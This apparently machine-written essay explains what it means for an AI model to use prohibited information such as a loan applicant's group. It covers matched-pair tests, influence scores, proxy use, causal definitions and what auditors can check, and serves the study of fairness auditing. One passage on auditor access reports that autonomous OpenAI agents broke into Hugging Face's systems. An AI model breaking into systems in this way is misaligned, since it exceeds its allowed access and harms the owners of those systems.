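# What it means for an AI model to use information, and how to verify that it did not

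## What a ban on using information asks of a model

Many laws and policies let a decision-maker hold a piece of information but forbid it from affecting a particular decision. In the United States, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because of their race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Under *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, one of the detailed rules written by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a lender "may consider any information obtained" so long as it does not use the information to discriminate on one of these grounds. With some exceptions, it may not take any of them "into account in any system of evaluating the creditworthiness of applicants". A lender that hands the decision to an AI model therefore needs to know what the model would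 have to be like for the lender to comply.

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a completed application form, into an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". Developers usually train a model instead of writing its rules by hand. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Many current models are neural networks, which compute many intermediate numbers, called activations, between input and output. Nobody chose what each activation stands for, so reading the program does not reveal which facts about the applicant went into the decision, whereas reading a short list of rules might.

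Prohibited information is information that a rule bars from affecting a given decision. A personal characteristic that is prohibited, such as race or sex, is usually called a protected attribute. Outside discrimination law, prohibited information can include privileged documents in a lawsuit, inside information at a trading firm, the answer key to a test, or files that a user told a software agent to leave alone.

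Such rules often separate facts that are correlated. Under the lending regulation, a lender may consider whether the applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the telephone listing is in the applicant's name. It may consider immigration status but not national origin. It also may not use statistics about how likely a category of people is to have children and lose income as a result. This last rule prohibits an inference, regardless of which fields the form contains. A compliant model must therefore respond to one fact but not to another that is closely correlated with it.

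### Four different facts

Suppose the prohibited information is the applicant's group. An engineer who examines the lender's model could establish any of four things:

- The lender supplies the group to the model, for instance as a field on the form.
- The group is inferable from the other fields, whether or not anyone infers it.
- The group is present in the activations, meaning that a separately trained predictor could recover it from them.
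- The group changes the output: the same application, with only the group altered, gets a different decision.

People often infer one of these from another, and most of those inferences are invalid. For example, withholding an applicant's group from a model does not make the group irrelevant to who gets a loan. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) describes FairSquare, a tool that tries to prove whether a decision program gives favourable decisions to members of two groups at similar rates. None of the decision trees in the test read the applicant's sex, yet several were unfair. Every program on which the tool reached a conclusion passed when the simulated people's traits were independent of one another, but many failed when the traits were correlated.

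A ban on using information also can't sensibly require that a system be unable to infer it. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) starts with the American retailer Target, which drew criticism in 2012 for using customers' shopping histories to predict which of them were pregnant and marketing baby products to them. No technical guarantee can stop a company with detailed records and good background knowledge from working out some such facts. Datta and colleagues instead propose that systems "simulate ignorance" of the protected information, either by never inferring it or by not letting the inference affect the decision.

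Information can likewise be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) treats presence and use as separate conditions for saying that a language model represents a property of its input. One is that the activations bear information about the property, and another is that the system uses that information to perform its task. A network might carry the applicant's group in its activations because it processes the whole form, and still decide on income alone. Inferring presence from an effect on the output is safer. If altering only the group field changes the decision, then the lender supplied the group, and the alteration must have changed the computation that produced the decision.

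Research definitions of "use" fall into three families. Under an availability definition, a model uses any information that can be recovered from inside it. Under a dependence definition, it uses information when its output would change if the information were different. Under an importance definition, it uses an input to the degree that a numerical score attributes the model's output or accuracy to that input. These scores depend on how the input is changed. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) explains that replacing an input with a value drawn from the whole population measures the model's overall reliance on it, while drawing only from values that fit the other inputs measures what the input contributes beyond them.

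### Three models

A small invented example illustrates the disagreement. Each applicant has three features. Group is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Income is high or low with equal probability, independently of group. Postcode is also 0 or 1, and it matches group 90% of the time, whatever the income. Three lenders each use a different model.

| Model | Approves when | Approval rate, group 0 | Approval rate, group 1 |
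|---|---|---|---|
| A | income is high | 50% | 50% |
| B | income is high and group is 0 | 50% | 0% |
| C | income is high and postcode is 0 | 45% | 5% |

The figures for model C are the share of each group that meets both conditions. Half of group 0 has a high income, and 90% of those people live in postcode 0, which gives 45%. Half of group 1 also has a high income, but only 10% of those people live in postcode 0, which gives 5%.

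Model A does not use group, even if the lender puts the group on every form it submits. Model B does, because changing only the group of a high-income applicant from group 0 turns an approval into a refusal. Two inputs that differ only in the fact under test are called a matched pair. A model makes direct use of the fact if its decision differs within at least one matched pair.

People disagree about model C. No matched pair will show a difference, because its rule does not include group. A lender could truthfully tell any refused applicant that they would also have been refused if they had belonged to the other group and lived at the same address. But C's approval rates are close to B's. The two models make the same decision for 95% of applicants and differ only on high-income applicants whose postcode does not match their group. A lender who wanted to use B but feared getting caught could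 use C instead and get mostly the same decisions.

Postcode in this example is a proxy, a permitted piece of information that predicts the prohibited one. C makes proxy use of group because it reads the postcode and the postcode affects its output. The dispute is over whether a ban on using group covers proxy use. The answer may depend partly on what else postcode predicts. It carries no information about income here, since income is independent of group and of postcode. If it also carries none about repayment, its only apparent role in the rule is to sort people by group, but the lender has some defence for using it if it does predict repayment.

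Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, tested this with four recent language models. Each model read numerical descriptions of two simulated patients and chose which to treat first. A group label that never appeared in the text shifted some of the fields. In one condition, those fields carried no information about how ill a patient was. Wu and Xiao then gave one patient the values that patient would have had in the other group, and changed nothing else. The probability that the model chose that patient moved by 21 to 29 percentage points on average. The models had seen eighty labelled examples, and a simple statistical method given the same examples put no weight on those fields, on average.

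The size of such a shift does not show whether it was warranted. One of the four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, shifted by 24 points when the fields predicted nothing, and by 21 points in a condition where the statistical method shifted by 23. The evidence supported none of the first shift and almost all of the second, though they were about the same size. Wu and Xiao leave open whether any particular reliance is lawful or fair.

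Under the lending regulation, the answer for C depends partly on people's intentions, which are outside the model. The regulation covers neutral criteria only insofar as they work as proxies that someone designed or applied intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. Until this year it also recognised an "effects test", under which unequal results from a neutral rule could be enough for a claim. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed that test. Two lenders could therefore run identical copies of model C and only one of them be breaking the rule, if their intentions differed.

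### What an auditor can look at

Someone has to check all this, and how much they can check depends on the access the lender or developer gives them. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic assessment of a system, its development or use, and the relevant evidence, against specified criteria. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations or, for an ordinary program, its code. Access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results is separate, and is sometimes called outside-the-box access.

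Outside auditors of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. Access was more limited still after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses the episode to argue for settling what auditors are entitled to.

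How much the access matters depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and their access to the internals of the audited model. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access did in estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, which for the lenders' models would be 0 points for A, 50 for B and 40 for C. Access to the model's internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to a different one.

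Estimating the gap does not show where it comes from. A black-box auditor who can set each field separately can tell B from C with a single query, by submitting an applicant with a high income, group 0 and postcode 1, whom B approves and C refuses. The fields are harder to separate when a language model reads free text. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tests requirements such as that a credit-scoring model's predictions should not vary with gender. Instead of rewriting the applications, it alters the model's activations along a direction that corresponds to the protected attribute. Across four simulated tasks, including lending and college admissions, it found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even in settings where standard input-and-output tests had shown little or none.

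### Why non-use is harder to prove

An auditor can prove that model B uses group by finding one matched pair with two different decisions, but to prove that model A does not use group, the auditor has to show that the decisions are the same in every possible matched pair. No choice of method removes this difficulty. The proof from one pair assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often do not, and then a single difference could be chance.

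The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software, that testing can reveal bugs but "never to show their absence". The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for programs with a finite set of inputs, since one can try them all. This is feasible for the lenders' models, whose three two-valued features allow eight kinds of applicant. These form four matched pairs for group, which an auditor can go through in a minute. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions allows more than a million combinations, and nobody could list every possible input to a model that reads a letter from the applicant.

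Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, show how unequal the two tasks are in practice. Their tool follows the path an input takes through a network, then uses a solver to search for a changed input that would take a different path. They searched 25 small networks for two inputs that differed only in race, age or sex but received different classifications, and found such a pair in 23 of them. In one network, they found a pair from the first starting input.

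Failing to find a pair meant much less. On one of the two remaining networks, the tool tried 1,500 starting inputs over a recorded running time of about fourteen and a half hours and found no pair, but an older tool, Fairify, had found one in the same network within a half-hour limit. Random testing did worse. For five of the networks, sampling inputs and altering the protected attribute at random changed 0% of decisions, yet a directed search by at least one of the tools found a pair. An auditor who had stopped at the random sample would have cleared all five. Such a sample supports only the weaker claim that changed decisions are rare among inputs like those sampled.

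Huang and colleagues also tried to prove that a network did not use age. They took five networks, set every weight leading out of the age input to zero so that age could not reach the output, and gave the tool half an hour to confirm this by exhausting every path. It succeeded with two of the five, one in 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the time limit. Those two proofs apply to the mathematical description of the network that the solver worked on, and do not automatically cover rounding errors in the running program. Proving non-use is hard partly because no single run can establish it. An auditor has to compare what the program does on two inputs at once, for all such pairs, which *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) calls "a notoriously hard problem".

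All of this concerns only direct use. Model C passes each of its four matched pairs, so an auditor who has checked them has proved that C makes no direct use of group, but that does not settle the argument about C. If the ban extends to proxies, the auditor must also rule out every permitted field, and every combination of fields, that could stand in for the prohibited one.

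## Defining use by whether the output would change

A model is a function f(x, y), where x is the prohibited input and y is everything else the model receives. The model uses x if and only if f(x1, y) ≠ f(x2, y) for some x1, x2 and y. Of the three lenders' models, only B uses group under this definition.

The definition depends on what a program computes, not how. *Abstract Semantic Dependency* (Cousot, 2019) gives a two-line program that copies x into y and then subtracts x from y. The program reads x twice, but y always ends up as 0. An auditor who searched code like this for mentions of a prohibited field would wrongly report a violation.

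### From secret commands to unused inputs

The definition derives from work on computer security. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines a property called non-interference, which holds when what some users of a system do stays hidden from others. One group of users does not interfere with a second if, for every sequence of commands from all the users, deleting the first group's commands would not change what anyone in the second group sees at the end. For example, if a file did not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, changing and deleting it do not interfere with a user, that user will always be told that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done with those commands.

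For a lending model, the prohibited input corresponds to the first group's commands, and the decision to what the second group sees. The exact wording of the specification matters in practice. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the non-interference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that make it harder to tell what a proof implies for security.

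*An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) uses a similar definition for the opposite purpose, to catch programs that ignore data they should use. One of its motivating examples is "Growth in a Time of Debt", an influential 2010 economics paper whose analysis left out some data because of a programming error. Urban and Müller define an input as unused if, with the other inputs held fixed, every outcome the program can reach with one value of that input can also be reached with any other value. This matches the basic definition for programs that always halt and always give the same answer to the same input, but differs for programs that may run forever or have more than one possible outcome for the same input.

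Urban and Müller count a program running forever as an outcome. One of their examples marks a pupil as passing and then, if the pupil failed English, enters an endless loop. Comparing finished results would show no difference, since the program only ever finishes with one result. But the English mark decides whether it finishes, so the program uses it. A lender's equivalent would be a system that leaves applications from group 1 pending indefinitely. An input can also affect only how long a program runs. Cousot leaves such timing differences out of the formal definition, but notes that whether they should count depends on the application.

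Urban and Müller's treatment of multiple outcomes suits forgotten data better than discrimination. Suppose a language model whose answers vary from run to run approves applicants from group 0 with 90% probability and otherwise identical applicants from group 1 with 10% probability. Applicants from either group can be approved or rejected, so by their definition the model does not use group. A ban on using group in such a model needs the stricter condition that changing the group does not change the probability of any outcome.

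### Which inputs have to be tried

The basic definition requires the output to differ for "some y", so whether a model counts as using information can depend on which values of y are allowed. Read literally, the definition allows all of them. A model that ignored group except when the applicant's stated age was 300 would then be using group, although no real applicant would be affected. One argument for the literal reading is that someone hiding a rule in a model might choose that kind of trigger.

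Read literally, the definition can also count a harmless model as using sex. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a hypothetical form that records sex in two yes-or-no fields, "male" and "female", exactly one of which must be "yes". A model awards a bonus to anyone who is male and met their goals, or is female and met their goals. Changing only the "male" field to "no" for a man who met his goals removes his bonus. But the altered form then has "no" in both fields, which is not allowed. On every valid form, the bonus depends only on whether the employee met their goals.

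Limiting the test to realistic inputs can instead make it miss information the model does use. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, the law lets only women take three months of parental leave. Suppose a model considers only sex and refuses a bonus to every woman. A woman who took the leave has no realistic male counterpart who matches her in everything else, so no matched pair can show that her sex decided the outcome. An auditor would have to find the evidence in the model's decisions about women who did not take the leave.

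A third reading applies the test only to the individual applicant. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if changing only the applicant's protected features would change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Model B is a biased classifier, but half of its decisions are unbiased because it refuses low-income applicants whatever their group. Whether such an applicant has a complaint depends on whether the ban applies to the system or to the treatment of each person. A court applies the test to one person when it asks whether the outcome would have been different but for a protected attribute.

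### How much an input matters

A yes-or-no definition puts model B in the same class as a model that consults group for one applicant in a million. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, provide a graded version. Pick an applicant at random, replace one input with a value drawn at random from the population, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes. The probability that it does is the input's influence:

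influence of x = Pr[ f(X, Y) ≠ f(X′, Y) ]

Here X and Y belong to the same random applicant, and X′ is an independent draw of x. In model B, flipping group changes the decision for everyone with a high income, which is half of all applicants. Redrawing group at random leaves it unchanged half the time, so the influence is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The influence of group depends on the make-up of the population. If a share p of applicants belongs to group 1, a redraw changes an applicant's group with probability 2p(1 − p), and the influence of group in model B is p(1 − p). When p is 1%, that influence is just under 1%, even though the model refuses every member of group 1. For a single high-income applicant from group 1, the influence is 99%, because 99% of redraws put that person in group 0 and produce an approval. A low average influence is therefore poor evidence that a small minority is unaffected.

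Datta, Sen and Zick also measure an input's influence on group statistics, such as the share of women that a removal firm hires. In their example, replacing every woman's recorded gender with a random value changes nothing, while doing the same with weight-lifting ability increases the hiring of women by 20%. They conclude that the firm's classifier bases its decisions on lifting ability, even though lifting ability is strongly correlated with gender. But opposite effects can cancel out in such a statistic. For example, a lender might approve high-income applicants from group 0 and low-income applicants from group 1. If half of each group has a high income, each group's approval rate is 50%. Flipping group reverses every decision, yet redrawing group at random leaves both rates at 50%. Group therefore has no influence on approval rates, although its influence on individual decisions is one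 half.

An auditor can estimate influence by sampling. About 18,500 random redraws are enough to get within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence, however large the population is, according to the bound that Datta, Sen and Zick use. Such an estimate cannot establish that the influence is exactly zero.

### Three copies of the same fact

Changing inputs one at a time can also miss their influence. Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input influenced the prediction. Changing several inputs together was more likely to have an effect.

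A model can use information even if changing any single input would not change its output. Suppose a lender's model receives three copies of each applicant's group: the field on the form, a name that reveals it, and membership of a club that only one group joins. The copies always agree, and the model refuses anyone for whom at least two copies indicate group 1. Changing one copy leaves a two-to-one majority, so the decision stays the same, but changing all three reverses every decision.

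If an auditor tests the copies one at a time on realistic applicants, each has zero influence, and the auditor could clear all three. On the literal reading, the model does use each copy, because the group field decides the output on an impossible form where the name and the club disagree. Datta, Sen and Zick's remedy is to treat a set of inputs as one input and redraw them together. Redrawing the three copies together changes the group half the time, which gives an influence of one half.

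That works if the auditor already knows which inputs belong together. Testing every set of inputs is rarely feasible, since the number of sets doubles with each extra input. It would also be uninformative, because changing enough permitted inputs at once will change some decision of any model that does not give everyone the same decision.

### Causes that are not needed

Philosophers have long discussed outcomes that had more causes than they needed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) analyses an example in which an arsonist drops a match in a dry forest just as lightning strikes, and either would have been enough to burn the forest down. The fire would have happened without the match, and also without the lightning, so a simple but-for test implies that neither caused it. Theories of actual causation, which deal with the causes of particular events,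 are meant to handle such cases better.

*Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, applies the but-for test under changed circumstances, with a further condition restricting which changes are allowed. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match is a cause. By the same reasoning, each copy of the group is a cause of a refusal in the voting model, because if the name had indicated group 0, the form field would have decided the vote.

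Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter. It lets one hold other facts at their actual values, but not change them. Under this definition, no single copy is a cause, but any two copies together are, because changing two reverses the vote. Each copy is then "part of a cause". The revision fixes an odd result in the earlier versions. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the earlier versions do not count the people who voted for B as causes of A's victory, but do count them once a third candidate is on the ballot, even if that candidate gets no votes. An auditor who relied on the earlier versions could therefore list a fact that counted against an applicant as a cause of the applicant's approval.

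Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give a graded version, in which each cause has a degree of responsibility that is lower the more other facts would have to change before that cause became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election won 11–0, where five votes would have to change before any one voter was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the 3–0 vote among the copies, one change is enough, so each copy's responsibility is 1/2, even though its influence, taken singly, was zero.

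The difference affects model B too. A low-income applicant from group 1 fails both of its conditions, just as the forest had two sources of fire. Changing only the group would not reverse the refusal, so the decision is unbiased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, group is still a cause of the refusal, though under the 2015 revision it is only part of a cause. A quarter of all applicants are in this position. Someone who thinks the ban protects people from losing a loan because of their group will prefer Darwiche and Hirth's definition, while someone who thinks group should not be among the grounds for refusal at all will prefer Halpern and Pearl's.

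### Sufficient reasons

Legal scholars have a related test, known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. Darwiche and Hirth's logical account of decisions also starts from sufficiency. They define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of facts about an applicant that guarantees the decision, whatever the applicant's other features are. These are the sufficient reasons for model B's decisions:

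| Applicant | Decision | Decision if only group changes | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, group 0 | approve | refuse | high income and group 0 together |
| High income, group 1 | refuse | approve | group 1 |
| Low income, group 0 | refuse | refuse | low income |
| Low income, group 1 | refuse | refuse | low income; group 1 |

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If one reason contains none, that reason still holds after any change to the protected features, so the decision stays the same. They also prove that a classifier is biased exactly when a protected feature appears in at least one sufficient reason for at least one decision. The refusal in the last row of the table is unbiased, since low income is enough to explain it, but its other sufficient reason includes group, so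 the model will treat some other applicant differently because of group.

In the three-copies model, a refusal has three sufficient reasons, one for each pair of copies. If the law protects only the form field, the refusal is unbiased because the name and the club together are a sufficient reason that doesn't include the form field. The classifier is still biased because the other two reasons do include it. If all three copies are protected, every decision is biased.

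This analysis allows for applicants whose copies disagree, but no such applicants exist. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, show that ruling out impossible combinations never makes reasons more complicated and sometimes makes them shorter. Here any single copy becomes a sufficient reason, because it determines the other two. Gorji and Rubin treat reasons that always hold together as equivalent and keep an arbitrary one. An auditor using their method could correctly report that the model refused someone because of a club membership without ever mentioning the group field.

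Cooper and Bousdira's definitions of a fair classifier give different results in this case. One requires every decision to have at least one explanation free of protected features, and a stricter one requires every explanation to be free of them. If only the form field is protected, the three-copies model meets the first requirement but fails the second. It also passes their version of the matched-pair test, because no realistic form differs in that field alone. If someone has already classed the name and the club as protected too, the model fails all three.

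### What zero dependence guarantees

If f(x1, y) = f(x2, y) for every x1, x2 and y, then the model's output depends only on y. The lender could write the same value of x on every form and no decision would change. This is true in any population, however closely x is correlated with y. Anyone who knows y learns nothing more about x from the decision.

The guarantee covers only the outputs that the auditor compared. A model might give both members of every matched pair the same decision but assign them different interest rates. The guarantee also covers only the finished model, not the process that produced it. Suppose a lender's staff spent years refusing people from group 1, and a developer trained a model on those decisions after deleting the group column. The model cannot depend on a field it never receives, but its weights would have been different if the staff had ignored group.

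The guarantee also allows y to reveal information about x, as the postcode does in model C. Goguen and Meseguer said in 1982 that their approach did not address people who infer unauthorised information from authorised information. In their work on use privacy, Datta and colleagues define proxy use by two conditions. Something the program computes along the way must predict the protected information, and it must also affect the output.

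## Defining use when other inputs stand in for the prohibited one

Model C never receives the applicant's group, yet it makes nearly the same decisions as model B, which does. Datta and colleagues wanted a definition of use that covers models like C without covering every model whose inputs happen to predict something prohibited. They work it out on four imaginary retailers, all based on Target:

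- One takes pregnancy status from prescription records at its own pharmacy and advertises baby products to pregnant customers. This is explicit use.
- Another has no such records, but advertises to customers who bought two products associated with pregnancy, such as prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion. This is inferred use.
- Another advertises to customers who bought one product associated with pregnancy and one, such as camping gear, associated with not being pregnant. The combination is uncorrelated with pregnancy, so this is no use.
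- The last also picks out pregnant customers from their purchases, but hides this by advertising to some people who are not pregnant and who ignore advertisements anyway. This is masked use.

Masking can defeat an audit that checks only who receives the advertisements. Suppose half of pregnant customers and half of other customers notice advertisements. If the retailer advertises to the pregnant customers who notice advertisements and to the other customers who do not, half of each group receives the advertisements, but only pregnant customers notice them. The rates are equal, as they would be if the retailer ignored pregnancy, but the program computes a prediction of pregnancy to make its decision. Detecting this requires white-box access, which Datta and colleagues assume the auditor has.

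### What makes something a proxy

In Datta and colleagues' strictest definition, two facts are perfect proxies for each other if each determines the other. If prediction in one direction were enough, a customer's whole purchase history would be a proxy for pregnancy, and even the no-use retailer would count as using pregnancy. Pregnancy does not predict the whole history, but in this example it does predict whether the customer bought both the vitamins and the lotion, so the result of that check is a proxy.

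To apply the definition, take any piece of a program and put a blank in its place. The program has proxy use of the prohibited information if the piece's result is a proxy for that information, and if filling the blank with a different value can change the output. Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also give a graded version. They measure influence as Datta, Sen and Zick did, and the association between a piece's result X and the prohibited information Z as

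association = 1 − ( H(X|Z) + H(Z|X) ) / H(X,Z)

H(X,Z) is the entropy of the pair, the average uncertainty in bits about both, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The result is 1 for perfect proxies and 0 for independent facts. An auditor chooses a threshold for each quantity and flags any piece that reaches both.

In model C, the piece to examine is the postcode, which matches group 90% of the time. Knowing either one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, and these two uncertainties add up to 0.938 bits. The pair has 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, so the association is 1 − 0.938/1.469, or about 0.36. The postcode's influence is 0.25, by the same calculation as for group in model B. The two models differ on these measures only in association, which is 1 for B. For two yes-or-no facts that are each true half the time, a 75% match gives an association of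 0.10 and a 99% match gives 0.85.

The two-way requirement has awkward results when a proxy covers only part of a group. Suppose half of all applicants are women, 4% of the women are pregnant, and a lender refuses anyone who is pregnant. Everyone refused on this ground is a woman, but the association between pregnancy and sex is only about 0.02, because most women are not pregnant. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that the EU's highest court has nonetheless treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex.

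Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that would catch this case. The test finds the value or range of a feature where the group is most concentrated and compares the odds of membership there with the odds in the whole population. Among C's applicants, postcode 1 raises the odds of belonging to group 1 from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of nine. Sharma would set the same threshold for this factor for every group, because a fixed cutoff on the percentage of members treats groups unequally. A 95% cutoff, for instance, means a factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population but about 614 for one that makes up 3%. The test measures only what a feature could reveal, so a feature can fail it even if the model ignores that feature.

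### An impossibility theorem

A program's pieces depend on how someone wrote it. It would be neater to define proxy use by what a program computes, as the previous definitions of dependence do, but Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- Explicit use: if changing the prohibited input can change the output, the model uses it.
- Preprocessing: a model that uses the information still does so if one of its inputs is replaced by a calculation, from the other inputs, that always gives the same value.
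- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are statistically independent of the prohibited information, the model does not use it.

The proof uses three bits, X, Y and Z. X and Z are independent fair coin flips, and Z is the prohibited information. Y is X xor Z, which is 1 if X and Z differ and 0 if they match.

| X | Z | Y = X xor Z | Y xor Z |
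|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that reads Y and Z and outputs Y xor Z uses Z by the explicit-use property, because changing Z while Y stays fixed changes the output. By the dummy property, it still uses Z if it also receives X and ignores it. Suppose we delete the Z field and have the program calculate X xor Y instead, which always equals Z. By the preprocessing property, the model still uses Z. But it now outputs Y xor (X xor Y), which equals X regardless of Y, so by the dummy property we can remove Y without changing whether the model uses Z. The resulting model reads X and outputs X, and the first three properties imply that it uses Z. Since X is independent of Z, the independence property implies that it does not. Datta and colleagues' proof replaces Y instead of Z and reaches the same contradiction.

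They avoid the problem by making the verdict depend on the program's text. The program "Y xor (X xor Y)" contains "X xor Y", which is a perfect proxy for Z and affects the rest of the calculation, so the program has proxy use. The program "X" contains no such piece, so it has no proxy use, although the two programs give the same output for every input. Each of the four properties then holds when restated in terms of program text. For example, the restated dummy property covers only inputs that never appear in the text.

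A drawback of this approach is that a program with a constant output can count as using x. Cousot's example is a program that reads x twice and always returns 0, which amounts to the expression x − x. Replacing only one of the two mentions of x would change the result, so the program counts as using x. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) reaches a similar result in a logical framework, showing that wherever a proxy exists, one can construct two equivalent decision processes, one of which counts as biased. An operator could therefore pass or fail an audit by rewriting a program without changing any of its decisions.

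It is unclear whether the pieces of a neural network should be single activations, whole layers, or combinations of activations. The choice matters because group might be strongly associated with one of these but not the others. Datta and colleagues' programming language can express a neural network, but the resulting program would be too large to search. They leave the choice of better pieces to future work.

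### Finding proxy use and removing it

For simpler models, Datta and colleagues built a tool that measures the association and influence of every piece of a program and reports the pieces above the thresholds. A person then judges whether each reported use is acceptable. If one isn't, the tool replaces the piece, or something close to it, with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

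In one test, researchers trained a decision tree on about 48,000 US census records to predict whether someone had a high income, leaving out marital status. A tool for detecting and repairing proxies found that the tree used relationship status, which was almost the same information, as a proxy for marital status. When they deleted that field and retrained the tree, it used a combination of age, sex and capital losses as a proxy. Removing all three fields could have made the model much less accurate. The tool instead repaired the part that acted as a proxy and left most of the tree unchanged.

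Other tests showed why a person has to make the final judgement about whether using a proxy is acceptable. A model that predicted which Portuguese school students would get poor grades used short study time, which was a proxy for drinking alcohol. The researchers considered this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. They were more concerned about a model that targeted contraceptive advertisements in Indonesia and used low education as a proxy for religion.

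They also planted a proxy in a tree that predicted grades by inserting, at random places, a tree that predicted drinking. The tool found it every time. The share of predictions changed by the repair rose in proportion to the planted proxy's influence, so removing a weak proxy changed few predictions.

Datta and colleagues assume that the operator provides accurate information and does not try to evade detection. Their tool is guaranteed to find every proxy among the pieces it considers, but it can miss a proxy made up of many scattered terms, each with little influence. The auditor also needs the prohibited information for a representative sample of people, and companies often do not collect it.

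### Letting the postcode change too

Another approach still compares matched pairs, but lets inputs that depend on the group change with it. Model C refuses a high-income applicant from group 1 and postcode 1, and still refuses if only the group is changed. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) ask what would have happened if the applicant had belonged to group 0 all along, and so might have lived in a different postcode. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, its output has the same probabilities in the actual world and in that alternative one.

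Working this out requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person arises from other facts and from unobserved background factors. The auditor infers the applicant's background factors from the form, changes the group, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Suppose 90% of people would live in their own group's postcode whichever group they belonged to, and the remaining 10% would live in the opposite group's. Changing the refused applicant's group then moves them to postcode 0, and C approves them. Changing the group reverses C's decision for every high-income applicant, so C is counterfactually unfair to all of them.

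A different explanation also fits the data. Suppose 80% of people live in their own group's postcode because of their group, while the other 20% live in either postcode by chance. Half of that 20% match their group by chance, so the overall match is again 90%. But one in nine people in the refused applicant's position lives in their postcode by chance, and changing their group would not move them. The probability that the applicant would have been approved as a member of the other group is therefore 8/9 instead of 1. Even assigning people to groups at random would produce a 90% match under both explanations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are generally unfalsifiable.

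C is unfair under both stories, but it would count as fair under a third, in which a common cause, such as the town a family came from, determines both group and postcode. Changing only the group would then leave the postcode unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reply that anything that causes a protected attribute should normally be protected too. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that one must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

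Counterfactual fairness can also conflict with a ban on direct use. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone will overcharge them. Adding each driver's race lets the model correct for this preference, and in a simple linear version makes it counterfactually fair. A matched-pair test for direct use would flag the model that includes race but not the unfair one that uses only colour.

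Kusner and colleagues tried the idea on data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They assumed that race and sex affected all of these, and built models that relied on estimates of what race and sex did not account for. The typical error of these models was 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the causal assumptions, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex. That model's predictions changed when they simulated students with a different race. They used their causal model to run the simulation, so it could not show whether the causal model was correct.

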